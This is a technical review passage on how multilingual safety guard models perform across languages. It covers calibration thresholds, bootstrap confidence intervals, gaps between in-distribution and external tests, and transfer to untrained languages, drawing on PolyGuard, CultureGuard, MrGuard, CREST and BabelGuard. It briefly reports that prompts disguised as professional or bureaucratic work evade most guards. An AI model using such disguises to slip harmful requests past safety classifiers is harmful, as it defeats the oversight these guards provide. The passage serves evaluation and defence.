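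The largest study of the question is *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). It covers 25 "decision models", its term for models that return a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. It tests them in 14 languages on 17 kinds of task, including judging harmful requests and toxic text. On the safety tasks, accuracy was 4.3 points lower in other languages than in English, while average confidence was only 1.3 points lower.

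Du and colleagues then found, for each model, the confidence threshold above which 95% of English answers were correct across all tasks. When they applied the same thresholds to Tamil, only 90% of the answers above them were correct, which is double the English error rate. Applications use this kind of threshold to decide which answers to trust, whereas guards usually use one to decide which prompts to block, but both uses depend on a score meaning the same thing in each language.

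Labelled data in the target language could mostly correct the threshold. On average, setting it on 50 labelled items per language gave 93.7% accuracy on the remaining items, and 200 items gave 94.7%. But restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of answers, compared with 86% in English. A person or another system must handle the rest. The models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil, and moving the threshold can't fix that.

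Another remedy, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For a two-way verdict, this changes the model's confidence but not how it ranks the prompts. With 500 labelled items per language, it lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.1% to 2.9%. A constant fitted on English overcorrected and left the models underconfident in other languages.

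A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a threshold safe to reuse. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a threshold on American English voice commands and applied it to 51 other language and country versions. ECE stayed low, but the threshold did not reliably meet its 95% target. This can happen because ECE averages over all verdicts, while the target depends only on the errors above the threshold.

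Setting thresholds by language also requires knowing the language of each prompt. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends against using one threshold for pooled data, but notes that language identification is weaker for low-resource languages. For code-switched prompts, it isn't obvious which language's threshold should apply.

Other kinds of shift cause the same problem. Pham and colleagues tuned a confidence threshold on development data so that their guard would decide at least 80% of cases and leave the rest undecided. Without their calibration training, the guard decided only 34% of cases on ATBench's agent logs and 41% on DynaBench's user-defined policies.

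Some methods come with a guarantee about false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from a sample of legitimate inputs and allows for the sample's limited size. In a test on emails, it cut the FPR of a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The guarantee holds only if new legitimate inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, so an operator who calibrates on English prompts and then serves Swahili speakers would lose it.

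### What an average can hide

Suppose one guard has an F1 of 88 in 16 languages and 40 in a seventeenth, while another has 85 in all 17. Both average about 85, but speakers of the seventeenth language would have good reason to prefer the second guard.

Real averages hide gaps this large. Across Du and colleagues' 13 non-English languages, accuracy on RTP-LX averaged 6.1 points lower than in English. The drop was 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai, but averaged only about 2 in the other 11. Each language had at most 100 prompts, so the individual figures are rough, but a 37-point drop is far too large to be noise.

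An average score can also rise while scores in the weakest languages barely change. In the hate-speech test, mean AUC was 0.63 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter version, but AUC rose by only 0.04 in Arabic and not at all in Latin-script Hindi.

Averaging F1 over datasets brings back the problem that datasets contain different shares of harmful prompts. A rule that flags everything scores 1 on both XSafety and MultiJail if every prompt in them counts as harmful. With its 0.61 on PolyGuardPrompts, the rule averages 0.87, which would be hard for many real guards to beat. Reporting recall and FPR separately for each language and dataset takes more space but makes such a rule easy to spot.

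### How much of a difference could be chance?

Yang and colleagues report F1 to two decimal places without confidence intervals. A bootstrap shows how much precision a test can support. For PolyGuardPrompts in one language, the researcher draws 1,699 prompts at random from the 1,699 with a harm label, putting each one back after drawing it, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher computes F1 on this sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

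Take guard B from the earlier example. On 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts, it would have about 603 true positives, 151 false negatives and 47 false positives, for an F1 of 0.859. The bootstrap range can be approximated by hand. Let m = tp + fp + fn = 801 and q = tp / m = 0.753. F1 equals 2q / (1 + q), and its standard error is roughly

2 / (1 + q)² × √(q(1 − q) / m) = 0.0099

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.84 to 0.88. This is too wide for the second decimal place of a score such as 85.90 to be meaningful.

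To compare two guards, a researcher should repeatedly draw the same prompts for both and record the difference in F1. If their errors were unrelated, two guards near this level would need to differ by about 2.7 points for the interval around that difference to exclude zero. Guards often fail on the same prompts, which narrows the interval, so a researcher can't tell from published scores alone whether a two-point lead is real.

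Smaller tests say less. On MultiJail's 315 prompts, a recall of 0.80 has an interval of about 4.4 points either way.

Translating a test into more languages adds less certainty than the item count suggests. PolyGuardPrompts, for example, repeats the same prompts in each language. The confidence interval for a guard's average F1 would be about half a point either way if its errors in all 17 languages were independent, but still about two points either way if it failed on the same prompts in every language. A sound bootstrap resamples the source prompts and keeps each prompt's translations together.

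Chance alone creates a gap between the best and worst language. When Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with 100 cases each and the same true error rate of 10%, the best and worst differed by 9.2 points on average. Bootstrapping this gap works poorly because the largest value minus the smallest can never be negative. The bootstrap's 95% interval included a true gap of 10 points in only 64–76% of simulations. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the outcomes between languages many times to see how large a gap would arise by chance. They also estimate that detecting one language with a 20% error rate among others at 10% takes about 200 cases per language, or about 800 if its error rate is 15%. These case counts apply separately to harmful and harmless prompts.

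These intervals describe one trained model, but training the same design again with a different random seed can give a different guard. When Du and colleagues trained some of their models three times, the average accuracy loss outside English had a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points, and they treated differences below 1.5 points as noise. Results for a single task in one language could vary more, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points for Tamil maths in one set-up. If a developer trains one guard and it scores a point higher than the last version, they can't tell whether the new method helped.

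A bootstrap treats the labels as correct, so its interval doesn't account for label errors. It also resamples only prompts already in the test set, so the interval can't predict the score on prompts from a different source.

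## How much of a guard model's lead remains on out-of-distribution data?

A guard model's lead over older guards can be much larger on a test its developers built alongside its training data than on other tests. Kumar and colleagues tested PolyGuard and five other guards on PolyGuardPrompts, which was built this way, and on datasets from other sources. PolyGuard led the best baseline by 19.1 F1 points on PolyGuardPrompts and by 4.3 on the other datasets. The two figures involve different baselines, mixes of languages and definitions of harm, so the drop doesn't mean that three-quarters of PolyGuard's advantage was an artefact of its own test.

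### PolyGuard's training data and baselines

PolyGuard's training set has 1.91 million prompt-response pairs in 17 languages. About 1.47 million come from the training portion of WildGuardMix, mostly machine-translated. The other 0.43 million are real conversations between people and chatbots from the public collections LMSys-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 did poorly on non-English text.

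Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned three models on this data: Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Ministral (8 billion), and a smaller Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) that they call PolyGuard Smol. They made one pass through the data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. They ran each evaluation once, so their tables don't show how much scores would vary between runs.

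The five free baselines were Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Defensive, MD Judge and DuoGuard, which supports four languages. The team also tested three commercial services (Perspective API, OpenAI's Omni Moderation and Google's text moderation), but only on the out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets.

The table gives F1 on harmful prompts. The OOD average is as published and covers the 12 columns from RTP-LX, OpenAI Moderation, XSafety and MultiJail. The last column is a recalculated average that uses only the non-English results and counts each of the four datasets once.

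| Guard | PolyGuardPrompts | OOD average, as published | OOD average, non-English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 87.12 | 74.88 | 68.8 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 86.02 | 73.87 | 67.2 |
| PolyGuard Smol | 83.76 | 70.36 | 60.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.98 | 61.03 | 55.8 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 66.45 | 70.54 | 64.5 |
| DuoGuard | 62.59 | 58.64 | 42.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.87 | 54.19 | 48.0 |
| MD Judge | 43.54 | 58.10 | 38.9 |
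| Google | not tested | 67.38 | 65.3 |
| OpenAI Omni | not tested | 63.95 | 58.0 |
| Perspective API | not tested | 48.73 | 49.5 |

Another team found a similar score for PolyGuard-Qwen on PolyGuardPrompts. *PGuard* (2026) reports 86.9 on prompts, the best result in that comparison.

PolyGuard Smol trails PolyGuard-Qwen by 3.4 points on PolyGuardPrompts and by 8.3 points on the non-English out-of-distribution data. A developer who looked only at PolyGuardPrompts would probably underestimate how much the larger model helps.

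### Separating a harder test from a lost advantage

PolyGuard-Qwen's fall from 87 to 75 could partly reflect differences between the tests rather than worse performance on unfamiliar data. The tests differ in difficulty, in their share of harmful prompts, and in what they count as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes inconsistent safety policies across public test sets. For example, Qwen3Guard's verdicts matched the labels in Aegis better when its middle verdict, "controversial", counted as unsafe.

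The baselines give a rough control. None of them trained on PolyGuard's data, so if the OOD tests were simply harder, their scores should fall too. For any one baseline,

change in lead = (PolyGuard's change) − (baseline's change)

PolyGuard-Qwen scored 12.2 points lower on the published OOD average than on PolyGuardPrompts. The five free baselines averaged 60.3 on PolyGuardPrompts and 60.5 on the OOD tests. Aegis-Defensive gained 4 points and MD Judge almost 15. By this comparison, the OOD tests were no harder, and PolyGuard's entire drop came from losing an advantage it had on its own test.

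However, the two tests have different mixes of languages. PolyGuardPrompts has 16 non-English versions for every English one, whereas half of the columns in the OOD average are English, so the OOD average favors guards that work mainly in English. MD Judge averages 81 on the English columns and 35 on the others, so its apparent gain of 15 points comes from the English half.

The non-English average is a fairer match. The five free baselines drop about 10 points on it, to 49.8, while PolyGuard-Qwen drops 18. More than half of PolyGuard's drop therefore looks like the effect of a harder test, and roughly 8 points look like a smaller lead over the baselines. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the baseline. PolyGuard's lead shrinks by 16 points over Aegis-Defensive and by 6 over Llama Guard 3, but grows by 2 over DuoGuard.

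The drop in PolyGuard-Qwen's lead from 19.1 to 4.3 points also reflects a change in the baseline used for comparison. The best baseline was Llama Guard 3 on PolyGuardPrompts and Aegis-Defensive on the published OOD average. PolyGuard-Qwen still leads Llama Guard 3 by about 14 points on that average.

### The closest baseline outside English

On the non-English columns, Google's service is closest to PolyGuard-Qwen, trailing by 3.5 points. That lead depends on one dataset, OpenAI Moderation, where PolyGuard-Qwen scored 69.5 and Google 53.9. Without it, Google would be ahead by half a point. OpenAI Moderation is also the only one of the four datasets whose own labels mark a substantial share of prompts as harmless, so Google's low F1 there could come from false alarms, which would barely lower its scores on the other datasets. Kumar and colleagues don't report the false-positive rates needed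 to check this.

Aegis-Defensive scores 4.3 points below PolyGuard-Qwen on these columns, but Aegis-Defensive and Google's service both score higher than PolyGuard Smol. In English, with each dataset again counted once, the closest baseline is MD Judge, which scores 81.4 to PolyGuard-Qwen's 83.3.

Kumar and colleagues report the same F1, 83.21, for PolyGuard-Qwen, Aegis-Defensive and Google's service on the non-English part of RTP-LX. These scores need checking, because a copying error is at least as likely as three unrelated systems tying to two decimal places by chance. Any error would also affect the published averages, which include these scores.

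### Where the baselines win

The table compares PolyGuard-Qwen with the best baseline in each column. The XSafety and MultiJail figures use the labels based on Llama Guard 3's instructions, but the Aegis-based labels give the same winners.

| Dataset | PolyGuard-Qwen, English | Best baseline, English | PolyGuard-Qwen, other languages | Best baseline, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.3 | 97.1 (Perspective API) | 83.2 | 83.2 (Aegis-Defensive, Google) |
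| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 79.9 (MD Judge) | 69.5 | 74.0 (Llama Guard 3) |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 69.0 (MD Judge) | 35.3 | 41.8 (Google) |
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 91.2 (MD Judge) | 86.4 | 80.9 (Google) |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that two of PolyGuard's losses, to Perspective API on RTP-LX and to Google on XSafety, occur because these datasets have shorter prompts than its training data. This is possible, but they don't compare scores on short and long prompts. It also doesn't fit XSafety well. The English prompts there are the same requests before translation, so they should be about as short, yet PolyGuard-Qwen beats Google on them by 72 to 50. A simpler explanation for the RTP-LX loss is that Perspective API is a toxicity detector and RTP-LX is a test of toxic text.

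PolyGuard-Qwen's clear wins are all on XSafety and MultiJail, the two datasets that GPT-4o labelled for this study. On RTP-LX and OpenAI Moderation, which came with their own labels, at least one baseline matches or beats it in each column. GPT-4o also labelled the real conversations in PolyGuard's training data, so PolyGuard may have learned to agree with GPT-4o in particular. That can't fully explain its lead, because no single baseline does well on both RTP-LX and OpenAI Moderation. Across the four columns for those two datasets, PolyGuard-Qwen averages 79.6 and the next best system, Perspective API, averages 78.2.

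### Recall on the Patronus datasets

Kumar and colleagues also ran the guards on the unsafe items in the Patronus AI collection. PolyGuard-Qwen had the highest average recall at 81.3%, followed by PolyGuard Smol (78.8%), Aegis-Defensive (78.0%), PolyGuard-Ministral (77.3%) and Google (74.2%). Llama Guard 3 caught only 31.4%.

These averages don't all cover the same datasets. Aegis-Defensive has no result on ToxicChat or BeaverTails, and its average leaves them out. On the six datasets where both guards have results, Aegis-Defensive averages 78.0 and PolyGuard-Qwen averages 77.0. Perspective API also lacks two results, but its average includes them as zeros. Leaving them out would raise its average from 37% to about 50%.

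PolyGuard-Qwen's largest lead is on ToxicChat, where it caught 97.7% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 69.3% for Google, the best baseline. Kumar and colleagues found that including real conversations in the training data helped more on ToxicChat, which consists of real chats, than on any other dataset. On all three datasets of ordinary toxic text in English and Portuguese, Google flagged more than PolyGuard-Qwen did.

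Recall alone is weak evidence, since a guard could reach these figures by over-flagging. This is a practical concern for guards trained on WildGuardMix. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trained small classifiers on the English training portion of WildGuardMix and tested them on other datasets, including ToxicChat. The classifiers had high recall but low precision at the default threshold, which lowered their F1 scores considerably. PolyGuard works differently from those classifiers, so the result doesn't show that it has the same fault, but a recall of 97.7% on ToxicChat could come with many false alarms.

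### What translated data and real conversations each add

To find out which part of the training data helps, Kumar and colleagues trained each model on the WildGuardMix translations alone, on the real conversations alone, and on both.

| Model | Training data | PolyGuardPrompts | Multilingual OOD suite | Patronus recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Translated | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| Qwen | Real conversations | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
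| Qwen | Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |
| Ministral | Translated | 84.32 | 73.86 | 77.07 |
| Ministral | Real conversations | 63.11 | 75.35 | 85.76 |
| Ministral | Both | 83.44 | 73.87 | 77.29 |
| Smol | Translated | 82.22 | 69.99 | 74.84 |
| Smol | Real conversations | 59.40 | 65.08 | 72.21 |
| Smol | Both | 80.06 | 70.35 | 78.82 |

Adding the 1.47 million translated items to the real conversations raised Qwen's score by 20 points on PolyGuardPrompts, which shares a source with the translated items, but changed its OOD score by only 0.3 points. A difference that small between single runs could easily be chance.

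The PolyGuardPrompts column needs care. Its caption calls it an average F1, but it isn't F1 on prompts, where PolyGuard-Qwen scored 87.12 and not 83.79. It appears to average all seven metrics that Kumar and colleagues report for PolyGuardPrompts: F1 on harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, plus two measures each for the lists of violated categories in prompts and responses. One of these measures is exact match. The other is Jaccard similarity, the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on either. For PolyGuard-Qwen, the arithmetic is

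(87.12 + 83.59 + 74.08 + 80.87 + 85.44 + 86.67 + 88.79) / 7 = 83.79

The same calculation reproduces the published figures for Ministral and Smol. Much of the 20-point gap could therefore come from recognising refusals or naming the right categories, rather than from detecting harmful prompts. The OOD column uses only F1 on harmful prompts, so the two columns measure partly different skills.

There are also more than three times as many translated items as real conversations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of its quantity. GPT-4o labelled the real conversations as well as XSafety and MultiJail, which make up two-thirds of the OOD average. This shared labeller may favour the models trained on real conversations.

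The other two models don't repeat Qwen's pattern. Ministral did best on both OOD tests when trained on real conversations alone, and adding translations lowered its recall on the Patronus datasets by 8.5 points. The small model did much worse without translations, scoring 5 points lower on the multilingual suite. Kumar and colleagues conclude that combining real conversations with translations makes the models more robust. That holds if the goal is a good score on all three tests. These single runs suggest that a developer using Ministral who cared only about the OOD tests would do better without the translations.

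They also tried removing poor translations. Checking every translation by hand would have cost too much, so they trained a classifier on GPT-4o's quality ratings and kept only the items it judged correct. The classifier agreed with GPT-4o on 82% of held-out items. After this filtering, Ministral improved on most test sets, while Qwen got worse on most. They suggest that noisy translations resemble the noisy text in toxicity datasets, so removing them widened the gap between training and test data. This could explain Qwen's results but not Ministral's improvement.

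The same training data can also help on one kind of test and hurt on another. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a guard for Southeast Asia trained on culturally specific prompts, without general safety datasets. In preliminary experiments, adding general data improved scores on general benchmarks but lowered them on the cultural content the guard was built for.

### CultureGuard on its own test and on five others

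The results differ for a second guard, described in *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025). The team built a training set of 386,661 samples in nine languages from Aegis 2.0, Nvidia's English safety dataset. One language model picked out the samples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them in English for each target culture, changing details such as names, food and festivals. The team translated everything with Google Translate, then translated each text back into English and dropped it if its safety label had changed. They also used a language model to remove poor translations. Finally, they added synthetic jailbreak prompts and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the result.

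The table shows F1 on prompts, averaged over whichever of CultureGuard's nine languages each test includes. "Own test" is the held-out portion of CultureGuard's main dataset. Granite Guardian is IBM's guard model, and Nemotron V2 is Nvidia's earlier guard model, trained on English.

| Guard | Own test | PolyGuardPrompts | RTP-LX | MultiJail | XSafety | Aya | Average of the five external tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
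| CultureGuard | 85.15 | 79.25 | 91.49 | 95.36 | 66.97 | 96.79 | 85.97 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 84.94 | 84.68 | 86.98 | 93.67 | 64.50 | 95.46 | 85.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 78.63 | 76.87 | 86.26 | 87.21 | 64.98 | 93.79 | 81.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.78 | 67.34 | 47.01 | 78.04 | 40.82 | 80.89 | 62.82 |
| Nemotron V2 | 63.92 | 57.62 | 66.45 | 72.08 | 35.31 | 70.95 | 60.48 |

CultureGuard leads PolyGuard-Qwen by 0.2 points on CultureGuard's own test and by 0.9 on the external tests. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 grows from 13 points to 23 on the external tests, while its lead over Granite Guardian shrinks from 6.5 to 4.2.

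Most of the external tests do little to penalise false alarms, though, because they seem to contain few or no harmless prompts. For Aya and the non-English parts of MultiJail and XSafety, the F1 and recall (r) that Joshi and colleagues report fit the formula F1 = 2r / (1 + r), which holds when every prompt is harmful. Most prompts in RTP-LX are harmful too. PolyGuardPrompts is the only external test with a large share of harmless prompts. There, CultureGuard leads Granite Guardian by 2.4 points and Llama Guard 3 by 12, both smaller leads than on CultureGuard's own test.

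It also trails PolyGuard-Qwen there by 5.4 points, but PolyGuardPrompts is PolyGuard's own test. The two guards make a useful pair because each one's in-distribution test is an external test for the other. Suppose PolyGuard-Qwen is better by g points in general, and each guard gains a points on its own test. Then

g + a = 5.43 on PolyGuardPrompts, and g − a = −0.21 on CultureGuard's test

which gives a = 2.8 and g = 2.6. Differences in difficulty cancel out, because both guards take both tests. On these figures, a guard's own test is worth about 3 points to it, much less than the 8 points estimated earlier for PolyGuard.

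The calculation assumes that both guards gain equally from their own tests, which may not be true. Joshi and colleagues used a jury of four models, including PolyGuard-Qwen, to check the labels of their culturally adapted samples, and kept a sample only if a majority agreed with the original label. This probably removed some prompts that PolyGuard-Qwen would have got wrong.

CultureGuard's lead over PolyGuard-Qwen changes more between tests on responses than on prompts. It leads by 5.1 points on the responses in its own test but trails by 1.3 on those in PolyGuardPrompts. Its lead in Joshi and colleagues' overall average is 1.1 points, but that average includes the prompt and response scores from their own test. Without those scores, the lead falls to 0.5 points.

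### Changes that an in-distribution test misses

Joshi and colleagues trained four versions of CultureGuard, adding one step at a time.

| Version | Own test | PolyGuardPrompts | Average of the five external tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and basic filtering | 84.84 | 74.85 | 82.37 |
| With cultural adaptation | 85.58 | 78.88 | 84.05 |
| With jailbreak data as well | 85.43 | 79.35 | 84.31 |
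| With quality filtering as well | 85.15 | 79.25 | 85.97 |

All four versions score within a point of one another on CultureGuard's own test, but the last version is 3.6 points better than the first on the external tests. A developer who chose by the in-distribution score would have picked the second version, which was not the best on the external tests.

The gain from cultural adaptation is more convincing than the gain from quality filtering, because adaptation raised F1 by 4 points on PolyGuardPrompts, where false alarms lower the score. Quality filtering raised recall on Aya, MultiJail and XSafety, but F1 fell slightly on both tests that contain many harmless prompts, so the filtered version may simply flag more prompts.

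### A retest on newer data

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested both guards. On PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard-Qwen had a prompt F1 of 0.89 and CultureGuard had 0.80. On CultureGuard's test, they tied at 0.86. This independent result matches Joshi and colleagues' finding that CultureGuard loses more on PolyGuard's test than PolyGuard loses on CultureGuard's. PolyGuard-Qwen averaged 0.77 and CultureGuard 0.76 across all the existing tests that Zhao and colleagues used.

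They also built a new test in 13 language settings. They used GPT-5 to extract rules from 17 regional AI regulations, then had language models write prompts that break or follow each rule, directly in the target language. Five models labelled every item, and only items on which at least four agreed were kept. The new test therefore changes both the source of the prompts and the harm policy.

The simpler prompts state the request fairly directly, and the refined ones disguise it as professional or bureaucratic work. Recall and FPR were as follows.

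| Guard | Recall, simple | FPR, simple | Recall, refined | FPR, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| CultureGuard | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

PolyGuard-Qwen has the best F1 of the four on the simple prompts, at 0.71, but it flags more than a fifth of the harmless ones. On the refined prompts, the small Llama Guard 3 has a higher F1 than PolyGuard-Qwen, 0.47 against 0.34, although it flags harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. None of these guards was given the rule used to label the prompts, so some of their misses probably come from differences in policy.

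Zhao and colleagues trained a guard, BabelGuard, on the training portion of this data. Its 1.5-billion-parameter version, which also judged the prompts without seeing the rules, led PolyGuard-Qwen by 14 F1 points on the simple prompts and 36 on the refined ones. On the existing tests, its average lead was 2 points, and it stays below 2 if PolyGuardPrompts is left out.

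## How do guard models perform in languages they were not trained on?

Guards usually do worse in languages missing from their safety training, and some do much worse. Yang and colleagues made an early measurement in the 2024 test suite, testing Aegis-Defensive, a guard with English safety training. The table gives its F1 on the three machine-translated test sets, in English and in each resource tier.

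| Test set | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 84.95 | 82.63 | 77.92 | 66.69 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.33 | 63.90 | 61.01 | 52.18 |
| ToxicChat | 63.83 | 53.70 | 45.00 | 23.08 |

Aegis-Defensive's score fell 41 points on ToxicChat from English to the low-resource languages, Bengali and Swahili, but only 18 points on Aegis. Both datasets were tested in the same languages with the same translation service. The guard was trained on Aegis prompts, so the translated ToxicChat prompts differ from its training data in source as well as language, and the two shifts may make each other worse.

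The guard's high false-positive rate in the low-resource languages on Aegis suggests that false alarms caused part of the drop. False alarms alone can cause a large drop. For example, suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful prompts on a test where 10% of prompts are harmful. If its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 50%, its F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.25, even though it catches just as many harmful prompts.

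### How MrGuard learned from a few translated prompts

Yang and colleagues later tried to close the gap with a small amount of translated data. They built MrGuard by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in two phases.

The first phase used about 30,000 English prompts from Aegis 2.0. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short explanation for each prompt's label. It also translated 2,000 of the prompts into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian and gave each translation a new verdict. The team dropped any translation whose verdict contradicted the original label. The model learned from this data to write an explanation followed by a verdict.

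The second phase used reinforcement learning on another 2,000 prompts. GPT-4o-mini translated each one and wrote two more variants with slang and local references. The model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and each answer received a reward r. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

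Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely. It rewarded answers for a correct verdict, the right format, and an explanation that helped a separate classifier reach the verdict. On harder prompts, it also rewarded explanations written in the prompt's language.

The team introduced these prompts in order of difficulty. They measured difficulty by translating each prompt back into English with a translation model and computing the similarity between the result and the original. Prompts with a similarity above 0.85 came first, those between 0.7 and 0.85 second, and the rest last.

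Low similarity can mean that the prompt is idiomatic, which is what the team wanted, or that its meaning has changed. One native speaker each for Arabic, Chinese and Russian checked 100 sentences. They gave 2 points if both the meaning and the label stayed the same, 1 if only the label did, and 0 if the label changed. In Arabic, plain translations averaged 1.98, but the hardest variants averaged 1.32, so at least a third of those variants must have changed in meaning or label.

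### MrGuard's results in held-out languages

The team tested MrGuard in its five training languages and in three held-out languages per dataset. Each cell below gives F1 in the training languages, then in the held-out ones. GuardReasoner is a guard model that also writes explanations, but it was trained only on English data.

| Test set | Held-out languages | MrGuard | GuardReasoner | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
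|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | French, Hindi, Swahili | 90.95 / 86.90 | 78.47 / 61.35 | 65.39 / 34.28 | 45.78 / 45.91 |
| Aya | French, Hindi, Serbian | 98.18 / 98.11 | 90.14 / 90.30 | 74.57 / 77.01 | 79.15 / 82.01 |
| XSafety | French, Hindi, Japanese | 94.56 / 92.06 | 83.12 / 80.80 | 74.36 / 60.63 | 61.87 / 60.89 |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts (chat subset) | French, Hindi, Japanese | 91.45 / 92.68 | 80.01 / 82.56 | 67.91 / 64.76 | 67.36 / 69.50 |
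| MultiJail | Italian, Korean, Swahili | 97.41 / 96.15 | 91.89 / 78.29 | 74.81 / 50.77 | 78.91 / 75.25 |

(Aya and MultiJail each lack one of the five training languages.)

MrGuard averages 94.5 in its training languages and 93.2 in the held-out ones. Its average lead over GuardReasoner, the strongest of the recent guards it is compared with, is about 10 points in the training languages and 14.5 in the held-out ones. The abstract claims a lead of more than 15% over recent guards in both groups.

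MrGuard's small drops in F1 correspond to larger increases in the share of harmful prompts it misses. The team counted every prompt in XSafety as harmful, so recall can be calculated from F1. MrGuard missed about 10% of XSafety prompts in its training languages and 15% in the held-out ones. Aya and MultiJail also contain only prompts counted as harmful, so three of the five datasets can't show whether false alarms rose.

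Most guards did better in the held-out languages on PolygloToxicityPrompts. Its texts differ from language to language, so the French, Hindi and Japanese ones may be easier to classify.

"Held out" refers only to MrGuard's training. WildGuard's safety training was entirely in English, so Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian were also new to it. Its fall from 65.39 to 34.28 on RTP-LX is therefore a difference between two groups of languages that were both mostly unfamiliar to it.

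On MultiJail, WildGuard scored 95.2 in English. If the published average weights all languages equally, it scored about 68 in Arabic, Spanish and Chinese, and 51 in Italian, Korean and Swahili. WildGuard's safety training included none of these six languages, so the gap between 68 and 51 must have another cause, such as how well the underlying model handles Swahili. The same calculation for MrGuard gives 98.2 in English, 97.1 in its other training languages and 96.2 in the held-out ones.

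Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, so MrGuard's split doesn't match its training either. Llama Guard 3's nearly identical scores on RTP-LX are therefore not evidence that it transfers well to new languages.

### What helped MrGuard transfer?

The closest control for MrGuard is Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 guard, which has the same base model and the same English training prompts but no translations or explanations. On MultiJail's held-out languages, Aegis 2.0 scored 19.1 and MrGuard 96.2, so something that MrGuard's team added made a very large difference.

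Most of the gain seems to come from the first phase. Without reinforcement learning, MrGuard scored 84.1 on RTP-LX, 95.1 on Aya and 88.8 on XSafety, averaged over all the test languages. Reinforcement learning added between 3 and 5 points on each, of which 1 to 2 came from training in order of difficulty. These averages mix training and held-out languages, so they don't show which step helped most in the held-out ones.

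Writing explanations may help guard models in new languages even without translated training data. GuardReasoner trained only on English, yet it scored 78 on MultiJail's held-out languages, compared with 51 for WildGuard. But GuardReasoner also had more training data than WildGuard and a different base model. A direct test would be to train MrGuard twice on English prompts alone, once with explanations and once without.

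On RTP-LX, MrGuard wrote its explanations in Hindi for 99.9% of Hindi prompts, although it was not trained on Hindi. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, rated 89% of the sentences in these explanations coherent, a slightly higher share than in English.

### CREST: training on 13 languages to cover 100

MrGuard's team chose a few major languages for training. Bansal and Mishra instead selected CREST's training languages by how similarly an encoder represents them. They translated MultiJail into 100 languages and passed every sentence through XLM-R. They averaged the word-piece vectors in each sentence, then averaged the sentence vectors in each language to get one point per language.

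They then sorted the points into eight groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest group centre and moves each centre to the average of its points, until the groups stop changing. The groups only partly follow language families. For example, Finnish and Hungarian are in the same group as Russian, and Georgian is in the same group as Arabic and Turkish.

Bansal and Mishra took one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in all, and trained CREST on translations of Aegis 2.0. The idea is that if XLM-R represents Hindi and Marathi similarly, a boundary learned in Hindi between safe and unsafe text should also work in Marathi.

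The CREST paper says it uses eight language groups because inertia was highest at that number. Inertia is the total squared distance between the points and their group centres, and it normally falls as groups are added, so this explanation can't be right as written. A larger gap is that the paper doesn't compare CREST with a guard trained on 13 randomly chosen languages, so it's unclear whether grouping the languages helped.

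### Does CREST perform as well in unseen languages?

CREST-Large averaged 86.34 in English over six test sets. In 11 languages it was not trained on, its averages ranged from 82.64 in Icelandic to 86.32 in Javanese, with a mean of 84.8. That mean is only 1.6 points below the English average, which looks like very good transfer.

However, the average combines four test sets that contain only harmful prompts with two that do not, and separating the two groups changes the result.

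| Test set | Includes harmless prompts | F1 in English | Mean F1 in 11 unseen languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes | 85.2 | 81.3 | −3.9 |
| JailbreakBench behaviours | Yes | 78.1 | 73.7 | −4.4 |
| HarmBench | No | 86.9 | 87.5 | +0.6 |
| StrongReject | No | 96.4 | 95.2 | −1.2 |
| RedTeam-2K | No | 82.8 | 84.2 | +1.4 |
| JailbreakBench judge comparison | No | 88.7 | 86.6 | −2.1 |

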